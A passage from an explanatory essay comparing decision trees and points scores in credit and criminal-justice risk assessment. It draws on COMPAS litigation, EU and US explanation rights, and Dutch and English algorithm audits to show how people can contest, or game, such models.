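│        ├── no:   5%
│        └── yes: 10%
└── yes: Less than a year in current job?
         ├── no:  12%
         └── yes: 24%
```

Her path is "missed payment, less than a year in current job, 24%", so the lender refuses her again.

If the lender publishes the model and shows the affected person the facts it used, she can check the whole calculation by hand, whether the model is a tree or a linear score. The two models differ in how she can challenge the result.

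| | Points score | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Facts as recorded | 26%, refused | 24%, refused |
| Her debt payments are really 30% of her income | 17%, refused | 24%, refused |
| She never missed a payment | 11%, approved | 10%, approved |
| Both records were wrong | 7%, approved | 5%, approved |
| She was promoted and did not change employer | 17%, refused | 12%, approved |

Suppose first that the missed payment belongs to someone with a similar name. Correcting the error moves her to a different leaf if the model is a tree, or takes two points off her score if the model is a linear score. With either model, the lender then approves the loan.

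Now suppose that the missed payment is real but the lender counted a debt she has already paid off. Correcting the debt removes a point from her score, though she still has one too many. It changes nothing in the tree, because her path doesn't include the question about debt. She can see this before she spends weeks collecting documents. But if the missed payment is also a mistake, correcting it moves her to the branch where debt does count, and her risk is 10% or 5% depending on which debt figure the lender uses. Correcting one error can make another matter, so she should ask the lender to fix both.

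She needs the whole tree to work this out, because her own path shows which facts led to her result but not which questions come next on the other branches.

The last row of the table shows a misapplied rule. Suppose she has worked for the same company for six years and was promoted eight months ago. The lender's facts are correct, but a clerk treated the promotion as a new job. If the lender's published definition counts time with the employer, she can prove the mistake. The mistake decides her case in the tree but not in the score, because the tree gives a new job more weight for people who have missed a payment. She could not have found the mistake from even a clearly laid-out model without the definition of "current job".

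### Disputing a combination

She may accept the facts and the calculation but still think the rule is wrong. With the score, she can argue that a missed payment should count for less than two points. That is a claim about all borrowers, which the lender can answer with data on all of them.

With the tree, she can dispute a narrower claim, that people who have missed a payment and are new in their jobs default 24% of the time. Suppose she missed the payment because her new employer paid her first salary a month late. The two facts then have a single cause that has since gone away, and the same may be true of others in her leaf. She can ask how many past borrowers the 24% is based on, and how many of them missed a payment only while changing jobs. If the leaf had 50 borrowers, 12 of whom defaulted, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 37%, so the true risk could be just below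 the lender's cut-off of 15%. She can also ask whether an equally accurate tree would have approved her.

A tree states a combination of facts and gives it its own risk estimate, so a person contesting a decision can dispute the estimate for her combination. If the lender uses a linear score instead, she can still ask for figures on people who share those facts. But the score contains no separate estimate for that group, so the lender can reply that its weights are right on average.

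A score also determines the result for every combination of factors, but someone has to work those results out. With three yes/no factors, an applicant could check all eight combinations and discover that the lender refuses anyone with a missed payment and at least one other factor. With ten factors, there are 1,024 combinations. COMPAS, a set of risk scores that many American courts and prisons use, produces a result that few people would guess from a list of factors. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections told its staff that a person who is young and unemployed, had an early first arrest and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for violence, even with no violent offence on record. The Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted this warning in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case about the use of COMPAS in sentencing.

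Stating the combinations openly can expose strange ones. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, give a short rule that an algorithm learned from data on arrests. It predicts a new arrest for

- men aged 19 or 20,
- people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

Under this rule, a 20-year-old woman with three prior offences is not flagged until she turns 21, while a 20-year-old man with no prior offences is flagged until he turns 21. Turning 21 therefore raises her predicted risk and lowers his, which no linear score could reproduce. Both could reasonably ask what justifies the difference. Rudin and her co-authors use the rule, which they don't recommend, to argue that people can criticise a model if they can see what it computes.

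The tree's advantage over a score is a matter of degree. A designer can also write a combination of factors into a score, as in the Public Safety Assessment, and an affected person can dispute that combination as readily as a leaf of a tree.

### Cases that the rule should not cover

Suppose the woman offered to secure the loan with savings she keeps at the same bank, but the lender built its model from records of unsecured loans. The facts, the calculation and the rule may all be right for unsecured loans, yet refusing her makes little sense. She could not find the problem in her path or her list of points, because the model has no question about savings.

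For this argument she needs to know what the model is for and which cases it came from. In *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, Cen, Siderius and colleagues propose that designers of such tools publish a specification stating what the inputs and outputs mean, where the training data came from and how the tool produces its output. Users would also receive an alert whenever the tool changed. According to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, criminal justice officials sometimes use tools outside their purpose, treating predictions of whether someone will return to court as if they measured the risk of a new offence.

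She also needs someone with the authority to set the result aside. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with an assessment such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the assessment leaves out.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

When the formula is secret, even a plain factual error is hard to contest. *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler, describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez. He had spent 26 years in prison in New York for his part, at 16, in an armed robbery that left a man dead. He had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction when the parole board refused to release him in July 2016. One of its main concerns was his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct". Northpointe, which sells COMPAS, treats the formula as a trade secret.

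The inputs to this score included the official disciplinary record and question 19, on which the evaluator gives an opinion about whether the prisoner has "notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez could see on his form that his evaluator had ticked "yes", but he couldn't tell whether that answer had affected his score.

Rodríguez found this out by comparing his form with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man was reassessed with only that answer changed, from "yes" to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. With a published score or tree, Rodríguez could have changed one answer and recalculated the result himself.

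In September 2016 the staff member responsible for assessments agreed in writing that the answer should change. But nobody redid the assessment, even after the prisoner filed a formal complaint. In January 2017 he went before the parole board again with the same high score, and this time it granted him parole.

Wexler's account suggests that Rodríguez could not change the parole decision because nobody had to act on his evidence that the error had affected his score. He could not calculate the score himself, but he had strong evidence from the other prisoners, and it persuaded the prison's own staff. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, give a less detailed account, in which he could not change the decision because he could not show that the error had affected his score. A published formula would have saved him the work of gathering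 evidence, but it might not have produced a new assessment.

Question 19 would also be a problem in a tree because it asks for an evaluator's impression. Rodríguez noticed that evaluators had ticked "no" for some men with recent violence on their records. Even if the path shows exactly where the evaluator's opinion counted, that opinion is much harder to disprove than a wrong date or someone else's arrest, which a person can disprove with a document.

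### *State v. Loomis*

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and received a six-year prison sentence. The judge had a COMPAS report that rated Loomis high risk. Loomis argued that the use of the report violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because he could not see how COMPAS weighted his answers.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument. It pointed out that the report listed 21 questions with their answers, such as "12" for the number of earlier arrests, and that Loomis could check these. He could also argue that other information showed the scores were wrong. He could therefore challenge the facts, but he could not check the calculation or examine the rule.

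Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used his sex. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each person with others of the same sex. Anyone could have settled this by reading the formula. The court instead held that using sex was acceptable either way, because it made the scores more accurate.

The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may consider the scores, but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Every report must warn the judge that the formula is secret and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. It must add that some studies have raised questions about unfair results for minorities, that nobody has yet validated COMPAS on people in Wisconsin, and that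 it was not developed for sentencing. These warnings concern whether the rule is justified and whether it should cover sentencing at all. They may make a judge more careful, but they give a defendant no way to test either point.

Secrecy may have made little difference to Loomis's own sentence. The trial judge said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court found that the judge had given the score little or no weight. The clearest evidence of harm is in a separate opinion by Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result but wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and received few answers. Over her objection, the court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief about it.

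### The dispute over the COMPAS formula

Secrecy can also mislead outside experts. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives an equation for the violence score that adds age, age at first arrest and three subscales, including history of violence, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Rudin, Wang and Coker tested this equation on data from Broward County, Florida.

In the equation, only age and age at first arrest can lower the score. The lowest possible score at any given age should therefore belong to people first arrested at that age who have the lowest value on every subscale. If the equation is right, a plot of scores against age should have a straight lower edge. The edge they found was curved, so they concluded that COMPAS does not depend linearly on age.

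In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, based partly on a regression in which race still affected the score after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin and her co-authors argue that ProPublica assumed the wrong form for age, so its regression could have attributed an effect of age to race. Their own reconstruction is also uncertain, because at most ages it needs at least one person with the lowest value on every subscale, and they had none of the 12 answers behind the subscale for work and education. They acknowledge that only the makers of COMPAS can confirm the result.

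Northpointe's representatives replied that the equation was an informal description for practitioners, and that explaining how the score transforms its inputs was outside the guide's scope. They added that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its logic and scoring. Rudin and her co-authors answered in their rejoinder that the guide contains an actual equation, and that "every agency" does not include the person being scored.

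The exchange also showed that the researchers had been wrong on some points. They had described COMPAS as based on up to 137 variables. But equivant, as Northpointe is now called, had said in *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to a different paper, that most of the 137 concern a person's needs and are not used to predict risk. In their rejoinder, the researchers accept that the violence score depends on at most 26 of them. They also redid part of their analysis after Northpointe explained that COMPAS counts earlier arrests, because they had counted charges. If the formula had been public, the researchers could have looked up these details.

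According to the rejoinder, Northpointe described COMPAS as logistic regression on a small set of transformed factors. If so, the best-known secret risk model in criminal justice is a kind of additive score, which anyone could trace if the company published it. Loomis and Rodríguez could not trace their results because the formula was secret, and they could not have traced a secret tree either.

Companies say they need secrecy to protect their investment. Wexler replies that courts already order businesses to share secrets under protective orders, which limit who may see the information, with penalties for leaks. She also found competitors that disclose more. The developer of STRmix, a program for analysing DNA evidence, lets defendants examine its source code under such an order and says it earns most of its money from training and support.

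### European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right against fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent are exempt. If the exemption is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

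A lender might try to avoid these duties by buying a score from a credit agency and having an employee sign the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely closed this loophole in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, which held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. It refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

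The judges held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of how the agency had used her data to reach the result. A company must give such an explanation even when its model is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

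A short path would probably meet most of this standard. "Missed payment, less than a year in current job, 24%" is concise and identifies the data that the lender used. The lender would have to add neighbouring leaves, such as "10% without the missed payment", to show how different data would have changed the result. A list of points with its conversion table would do equally well. A path of 40 questions might fail because it describes every step, especially since many of its conditions could be unnecessary.

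The ruling therefore does not require a particular type of model. A lender with a neural network could comply by listing the changes that would have led to approval. But a lender can meet the duty more easily with a small tree or a short score, because the calculation is also the explanation.

A path through a tree is also easier to check, but a path quoted in a letter is evidence only if the lender really used that tree. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that the information CK had received was false, since the agency's actual profile of her had led to the refusal. The Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access.

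Proposed amendments to the GDPR were still going through the EU's legislative process as of 1 July 2026, after disagreement had delayed a vote, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not cover cases in which a person really makes the decision and treats a model's output as one consideration. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many of these. It applies when a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system significantly affects a person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

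The AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has no later date of its own, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, which includes the changes made by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 in July 2026. But the sections that define high-risk systems and set the duties for them apply to the listed uses, including credit, only from 2 December 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that its model is not yet legally "high-risk" and that Article 86 therefore does not cover it.

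A path would cover only part of an Article 86 explanation. It would show how the tree reached 24%, but not whether the loan officer followed the figure automatically or weighed it against the applicant's savings. A linear score's list of points would leave out the same information.

The Act has the same rules for trees and scores, but whether it covers a model may depend on how the model was made. One of its recitals excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined. A points score written by a panel of experts might therefore fall outside the Act, while a tree learned from data would probably fall within it. An applicant could then have a right to an explanation of the tree but not of the score, even though both fit on one page.

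### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

American law gives no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has long required lenders to give reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons for the refusal. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The reasons must be factors the lender actually used, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changes to Regulation B's provisions on discrimination, but not to those on these notices.

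A path easily supplies such reasons. The woman's notice could list "missed payment in the past year" and "short time in current job". If the lender used the points score instead, the same notice would be acceptable with "high debt payments" as a third reason. Listing the reasons separately leaves out what the tree adds, which is that the lender refused her because of the two facts together. She would have no reason to think that a few more months in the job would be enough by themselves.

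The commentary is easier to apply to point scores than to trees. One method it accepts for choosing the reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who narrowly passed. A tree doesn't assign points to individual factors, so the lender has to use another method, which the commentary also allows.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act is more useful when the facts are wrong. If a lender refuses an applicant in reliance on a credit bureau's report, the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors. The bureau must normally investigate within 30 days.

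### Does an explanation lead to a correction?

Some evidence suggests that people can get wrong facts corrected when the law provides a procedure. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 American consumers reviewed their credit reports with the researchers' help. About a quarter found an error that might affect their credit scores. About a fifth of all participants disputed an error and got a change to a report, and 13% saw a change in a score. They didn't need to know the scoring formula to dispute the facts, though most would have needed it to predict which corrections would change their scores.

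That study did not test explanations of a model or follow whether lenders reversed earlier refusals. The court cases are less encouraging. Rodríguez worked out which answer mattered and got a written admission, but no new score. In October 2019, CK won a final order requiring the agency to explain its assessment. The agency gave her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had already done enough. More than five years later, she was still in court trying to have the order enforced.

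These individual disputes became known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often explanations succeed. A fair test would randomly give refused applicants a bare notice, a list of points or a path with its neighbouring leaves, then count how many in each group got a wrong decision reversed. The experiments on reading trees and scores measured whether people could predict or change a model's output, which is only the first step towards getting a lender or a court to reverse a decision.

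## What does a transparent tree leave hidden or unfair?

A person may check every fact on their path, find no mistake and still have good reason to object. The 22-year-old's path through the court tree is "earlier arrest, under 25, 40%". Like a list of points, it leaves out what the court counted as the outcome, whose records the court used, how reliable the 40% is and who decided that 40% is high.

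### What the 40% measures

The court's records show new arrests, not new offences. Suppose half the people in each of two districts commit an offence within a year, and the police arrest 80% of the offenders in one district and 40% in the other. The records then show arrest rates of 40% and 20%. A tree will split on district, and its paths will show both arrest rates correctly, although people in the two districts offend at the same rate.

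An outcome can also combine different kinds of behaviour. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, found that "fraud" in the training data included unintended breaches of the rules, so an honest mistake could count the same as deliberate cheating.

The training data covered people the city had already investigated, some at random and others because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample, so a model trained on these records would tend to overestimate the risk for welfare recipients in general. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, whereas a representative dataset would have had about 880. Yet age affected the scores more than any other factor, and younger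 people got higher scores.

Rotterdam investigated the people with the highest 10% of scores. This kind of cut-off keeps the workload predictable, but it makes each person's result depend on everyone else's scores. A woman whose circumstances haven't changed can enter the top 10% because people with higher scores have left welfare. Using a fixed score as the cut-off avoids this, but someone has to choose that score, and the choice implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is.

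### Twelve defaults among 50 borrowers

In the loan example, the woman's leaf had a risk of 24% because 12 of its 50 past borrowers defaulted. The 95% interval of about 14% to 37% comes from Wilson's formula for a share p of n cases:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With p = 0.24 and n = 50, the interval is (0.278 ± 0.124)/1.077, or 14.3% to 37.4%. More borrowers would narrow it, but the path would look the same.

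| Defaults in the leaf | Risk on the path | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 50 | 24% | 14% to 37% |
| 48 of 200 | 24% | 19% to 30% |
| 120 of 500 | 24% | 20% to 28% |

Even these intervals are too optimistic if the lender used the same records to grow the tree. Like the ranges in the MacArthur study, they don't account for the search for groups with unusual rates. Suppose ten groups of 50 borrowers all have a true default risk of 16%. Each group will have eight defaults on average, but the worst of the ten will typically have about 12. A program that picks out this group will report a risk of about 24%, even though its members are no riskier than anyone else.

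The lender can avoid this by calculating the leaf's rate from records it did not use to choose the splits. It can also print "12 of 50" beside the 24%, so applicants know how few records the rate is based on.

### One day older

For a man with an earlier arrest, the four-leaf court tree estimates a risk of 40% on the day before his 25th birthday and 10% on the day itself, although nothing about him has changed that could explain the drop.

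The risk predicted by the two-point score also drops abruptly at age 25, from 19% to 10%, because the score gives a point for being under 25. A score changes smoothly with age only if it uses age itself. For example, if each extra year lowers the log-odds by 0.05, a 20% risk falls by about 0.002 percentage points a day. Many points scores don't change smoothly because they divide age into bands to make the arithmetic easier.

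In a linear score, crossing a threshold changes the total by the same number of points for everyone, but in a tree it can change the estimate a lot in one branch and not at all in another. It can also change which questions come next. The best threshold is often uncertain, since a split at 24 or 26 might fit the records almost as well as the one chosen. Averaging many trees with different thresholds makes the estimates smoother, but then there is no single path to follow.

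A decision with a cut-off changes suddenly at that point, whichever model is used. A lender that refuses people at an estimated risk of 15% will approve one applicant at 14.9% and refuse another at 15.1%. A smooth score at least gives nearly identical people similar estimates, but a tree can give them very different ones. Such a jump is sometimes justified, for instance if an 18th birthday changes which court hears a case, but the designer should usually check whether the risk really changes so abruptly.

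### Pooling different people in one leaf

A tree gives everyone in a leaf the same estimate, even when they differ in ways the tree ignores. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) argues that this pooling can harm a disadvantaged group even if the model never uses group membership.

Suppose a leaf contains 100 loan applicants from an advantaged group A and 100 from a disadvantaged group D. Applicants with savings repay 90% of the time and those without savings repay 60% of the time, whichever group they belong to. In group A, 80 people have savings, compared with 40 in group D. The tree doesn't split on savings, so it predicts the leaf's average repayment rate, 78%, for everyone in it.

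The savers in both groups, including the 40 in group D, now have no way to show that they are safer than average. The pooling also makes group membership informative. The average repayment rate is 84% in group A and 72% in group D, so a lender that cares only about repayment can do better by preferring group A. If the lender knew who had savings, it would gain nothing from knowing anyone's group.

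If the lender has enough money for 100 loans, it could use the leaf in several ways:

| How the lender chooses | Loans repaid | Loans that go to group D |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole leaf | 78% | 50% |
| Group A first | 84% | 0% |
| People with savings first | 90% | 33% |
| Group D's savers first, then at random from the rest | 81% | 62.5% |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the average quality of the people selected "efficiency" and group D's share of them "equity". They prove two theorems, which the second and fourth rows illustrate. The first is that if a rule ignores group membership and pools people with different true values, splitting its cells by group improves efficiency and reduces equity. The second is that every simple rule, including any decision tree that pools such people, has a more complex alternative that is at least as good on both measures for any number of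 people the lender selects, and better on both for at least one such number. They prove this by finding people from group D who are better than their cell's average, or people from group A who are worse, and ranking them separately.

The theorems depend on several assumptions:

- A person's group makes no difference to the outcome once all the other facts are known.
- Group A's advantage grows steadily with quality. For any two sets of facts, the ratio of group A to group D must be higher for the better set. Here it is 80/40 = 2 among people with savings and 20/60 = 0.33 among the rest.
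- Each cell's value is the true average of the people in it, and different sets of people don't have equal averages by coincidence.

The second assumption requires more than group A being better on average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which group A has the higher average overall, at 0.182 against 0.174, but when one factor divides people into two cells, group D has the higher average in both. Adding group membership to that simple rule helps group D. They leave open how far the assumption can be weakened.

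One objection is that the improved rule in the fourth row treats two people with the same savings differently because of their group, which would often be illegal if the groups were defined by race or sex. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that "group" could mean a poorer region or school, which selectors may take into account. But if the lender can't use group membership and only adds a question about savings, group D's share of the loans falls from 50% to 33%. Their own worked example shows the same pattern, since at some selection rates a rule that leaves out a relevant factor selects more people from group D than the full ranking does.

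Another objection is that the lender doesn't know the true averages. If 36 of 40 past borrowers in the new leaf repaid, the 95% interval for the repayment rate is 77% to 96%, which includes the original 78%. Dividing cells further eventually fits noise. The assumption about group membership can also fail if the recorded outcome is biased, as with the arrests in the two districts.

A points score also pools everyone with the same total, so the theorems apply to it too if the risk attached to each total is the true average. Whatever form the model takes, a designer worried about this should check which facts it ignores and whether those facts are distributed differently between groups.

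### Hundreds of trees in Rotterdam and Durham

Adding questions to a tree can reduce pooling, but it can also make the model impossible to read. Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs and 500 boosted trees. The inputs included caseworkers' subjective comments, some of them about people's appearance. To trace one score by hand, a person would have to follow 500 paths and add the values at their ends. Yet the city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than choosing people at random.

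Lighthouse Reports spent two years obtaining the code, the model and the training data, part of which the city disclosed by accident. To test the model, the journalists made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. Women were 1.25 times as likely as otherwise identical men to be in the high-risk group. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be in it as people with good Dutch. The journalists could not check whether these differences matched real differences in fraud, because the city did not give them the outcomes.

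The people affected knew much less. According to the Pulitzer Center, which supports investigative journalism, Rotterdam paused the model in 2021 after external auditors found that citizens couldn't tell whether it had flagged them. The city's code included a test for whether some groups appeared too often among people rated high-risk, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the test.

The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) of Durham Constabulary, an English police force, was a random forest. Its forecasts helped custody officers decide who could join a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution. Only people with a moderate forecast were eligible, so the boundary between moderate and high risk could affect whether someone went to court. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* reports on the tool's use between 2016 and 2021 and criticises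 it for being designed to overestimate people's risk. A defendant could not have seen this design choice by reading any one of the forest's trees.

Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, write that HART used 34 factors and had over 4.2 million decision points. UKAuthority's *HART system to assess risk of new offending* lists 509 trees, which makes an average of about 8,000 decision points per tree. Oswald and colleagues, who include people involved with HART, say that the police could publish every decision point but that understanding them would take a huge amount of time and effort.

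HART was much easier to test on new cases than to read. On nearly 15,000 custody events from 2013, its overall accuracy was 62.8%, down from the 68.5% its developers estimated when they built it. Among people who went on to have a high-risk outcome, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 52.7%.

### The Dutch student-grant formula

A readable rule can also be unfair. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a short formula to help choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give it as

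risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃).

R₁ depends on the type of education and ranges from 1.2 for the lowest vocational levels to 0.8 for university. R₂ comes from a table that combines the student's age with the distance to their parents' address. R₃ adds at most 30 points, based on the student's current age and their age when they registered at a separate address. A score of at least 60 counted as high risk. University students were therefore classed as high risk only if R₂ + R₃ reached 75, while students at the lowest vocational levels needed only 50 to be classed that way.

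The table for R₂ gives each combination of age and distance its own value, as the leaves of a tree do. The formula also has thresholds, so moving from just under to just over two kilometres from one's parents could change the score. The formula does not use ethnicity or country of birth as inputs.

Journalists exposed the problem in June 2023 by surveying lawyers. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023) reports that 32 lawyers described 376 court cases, and in 367 of them the student had a migrant background. The figure covered only students who went to court and relied on the lawyers' judgement of each student's background, but it prompted further investigation. One lawyer had already asked DUO for the risk profile and never heard back, according to DutchNews' *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023).

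Statistics Netherlands later supplied figures on students' origins. Holstege and colleagues used a program to divide 214,599 students from 2014 into clusters that differed in how often the formula rated their members high risk. They then estimated the share of students with a non-European migration background in each cluster.

| Typical students in the cluster | Rated high risk | Non-European migration background |
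|---|---|---|
| University students living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 50% | 41% |

The formula's simplicity helped the auditors because education, age and distance have only 160 combinations, so Statistics Netherlands could provide totals for each one without revealing any student's origin. But reading the formula could not replace those totals. The auditors also couldn't compare error rates across the whole student population, because DUO had checked the claims of only 3,179 students.

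The formula was probably only part of the problem. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often even when their risk was low. DUO's staff chose whom to investigate after seeing the risk category, so a student could not have found bias in those choices by checking the formula.

The education minister stopped using the profiles. The government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. Under EU law, a neutral rule that disadvantages an ethnic group can be lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. DUO had no adequate justification for its factors, and Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* notes that nobody had evaluated the process for a long time.

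### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. It was an explainable boosting machine, the additive model described earlier, with curves and a few pairwise interactions. Its 15 factors did not include gender, nationality, age or postcode. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how a council of welfare recipients and advocates persuaded the city to remove some factors, including age. The council still opposed the project as disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

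The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and flagged applications with a score above 0.56. The outcome was whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that its staff's labels were open to subjective interpretation. When the city tested the first model in 2022, it found bias against applicants without Dutch citizenship. Lighthouse Reports obtained the figures and calculated several measures of fairness:

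| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the second, so that mistaken investigations would burden each group similarly. Before retraining the model, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigation and more weight to those whose applications had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests, this removed most of the difference between the two groups.

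The city then used the new model on real applications for about three months in 2023. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations but was not much better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Amsterdam abandoned the project that November. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

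Being able to read the model helped people question its inputs, but Amsterdam found the bias by comparing outcomes between groups. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that examining the input categories could have revealed Rotterdam's biases in advance. That may be true of a model that uses gender and language, but Amsterdam had removed the most obvious categories and the bias still appeared. Reading the inputs is a useful first check that takes little effort, but it can't replace testing the model on real cases.

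Some critics think no such test would be enough. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government (van Trigt, 2026).

### Gaming a published rule

Publishing a rule lets people find its mistakes, but it can also help them evade it. A student who knew DUO's formula could commit the same fraud with a lower risk score by falsely registering at an address far from their parents instead of one nearby.

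A tree can make gaming especially easy because its path shows which threshold to cross. In the loan tree, people with a missed payment have a risk of 24% in their first year in a job and 12% after that. Suppose 30 people from the first leaf persuade their employers to confirm a false start date and join 70 people in the second. Their own risk is still 24%, so the risk in the second leaf rises to

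(30 × 24% + 70 × 12%) / 100 = 15.6%.

If the lender updates its estimates, this leaf will be above its 15% cut-off, and it will refuse the 70 honest applicants too.

But people can also respond to a published rule by lowering their risk instead of gaming it. If the 30 people stay in their jobs for a year and their income becomes steadier, their risk may really fall to 12%. That would benefit both them and the lender, and it could happen only because they knew what to change. A response is gaming if it changes a factor in the rule without changing the outcome. Paying off debt probably makes default less likely, whereas cancelling an unused credit card probably doesn't. A tree trained on past records can't show this difference, because debt and unused cards may predict default equally well.

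A designer can publish a rule more safely if its factors are hard to fake or if changing them reduces the actual risk. Factors such as age and past arrests are hard to fake, but they give people little chance to improve their result.

Random checks offer some protection when a rule is public, because nobody can avoid them by changing a recorded fact. They also show how often the rule misses people it rates as low risk. After the student-grant scandal, DUO switched to a random sample in which every student was equally likely to be checked. But random checks usually find fewer cases. If Rotterdam's model was 50% better than random selection, the city would need about one and a half times as many random investigations to find the same amount of fraud.
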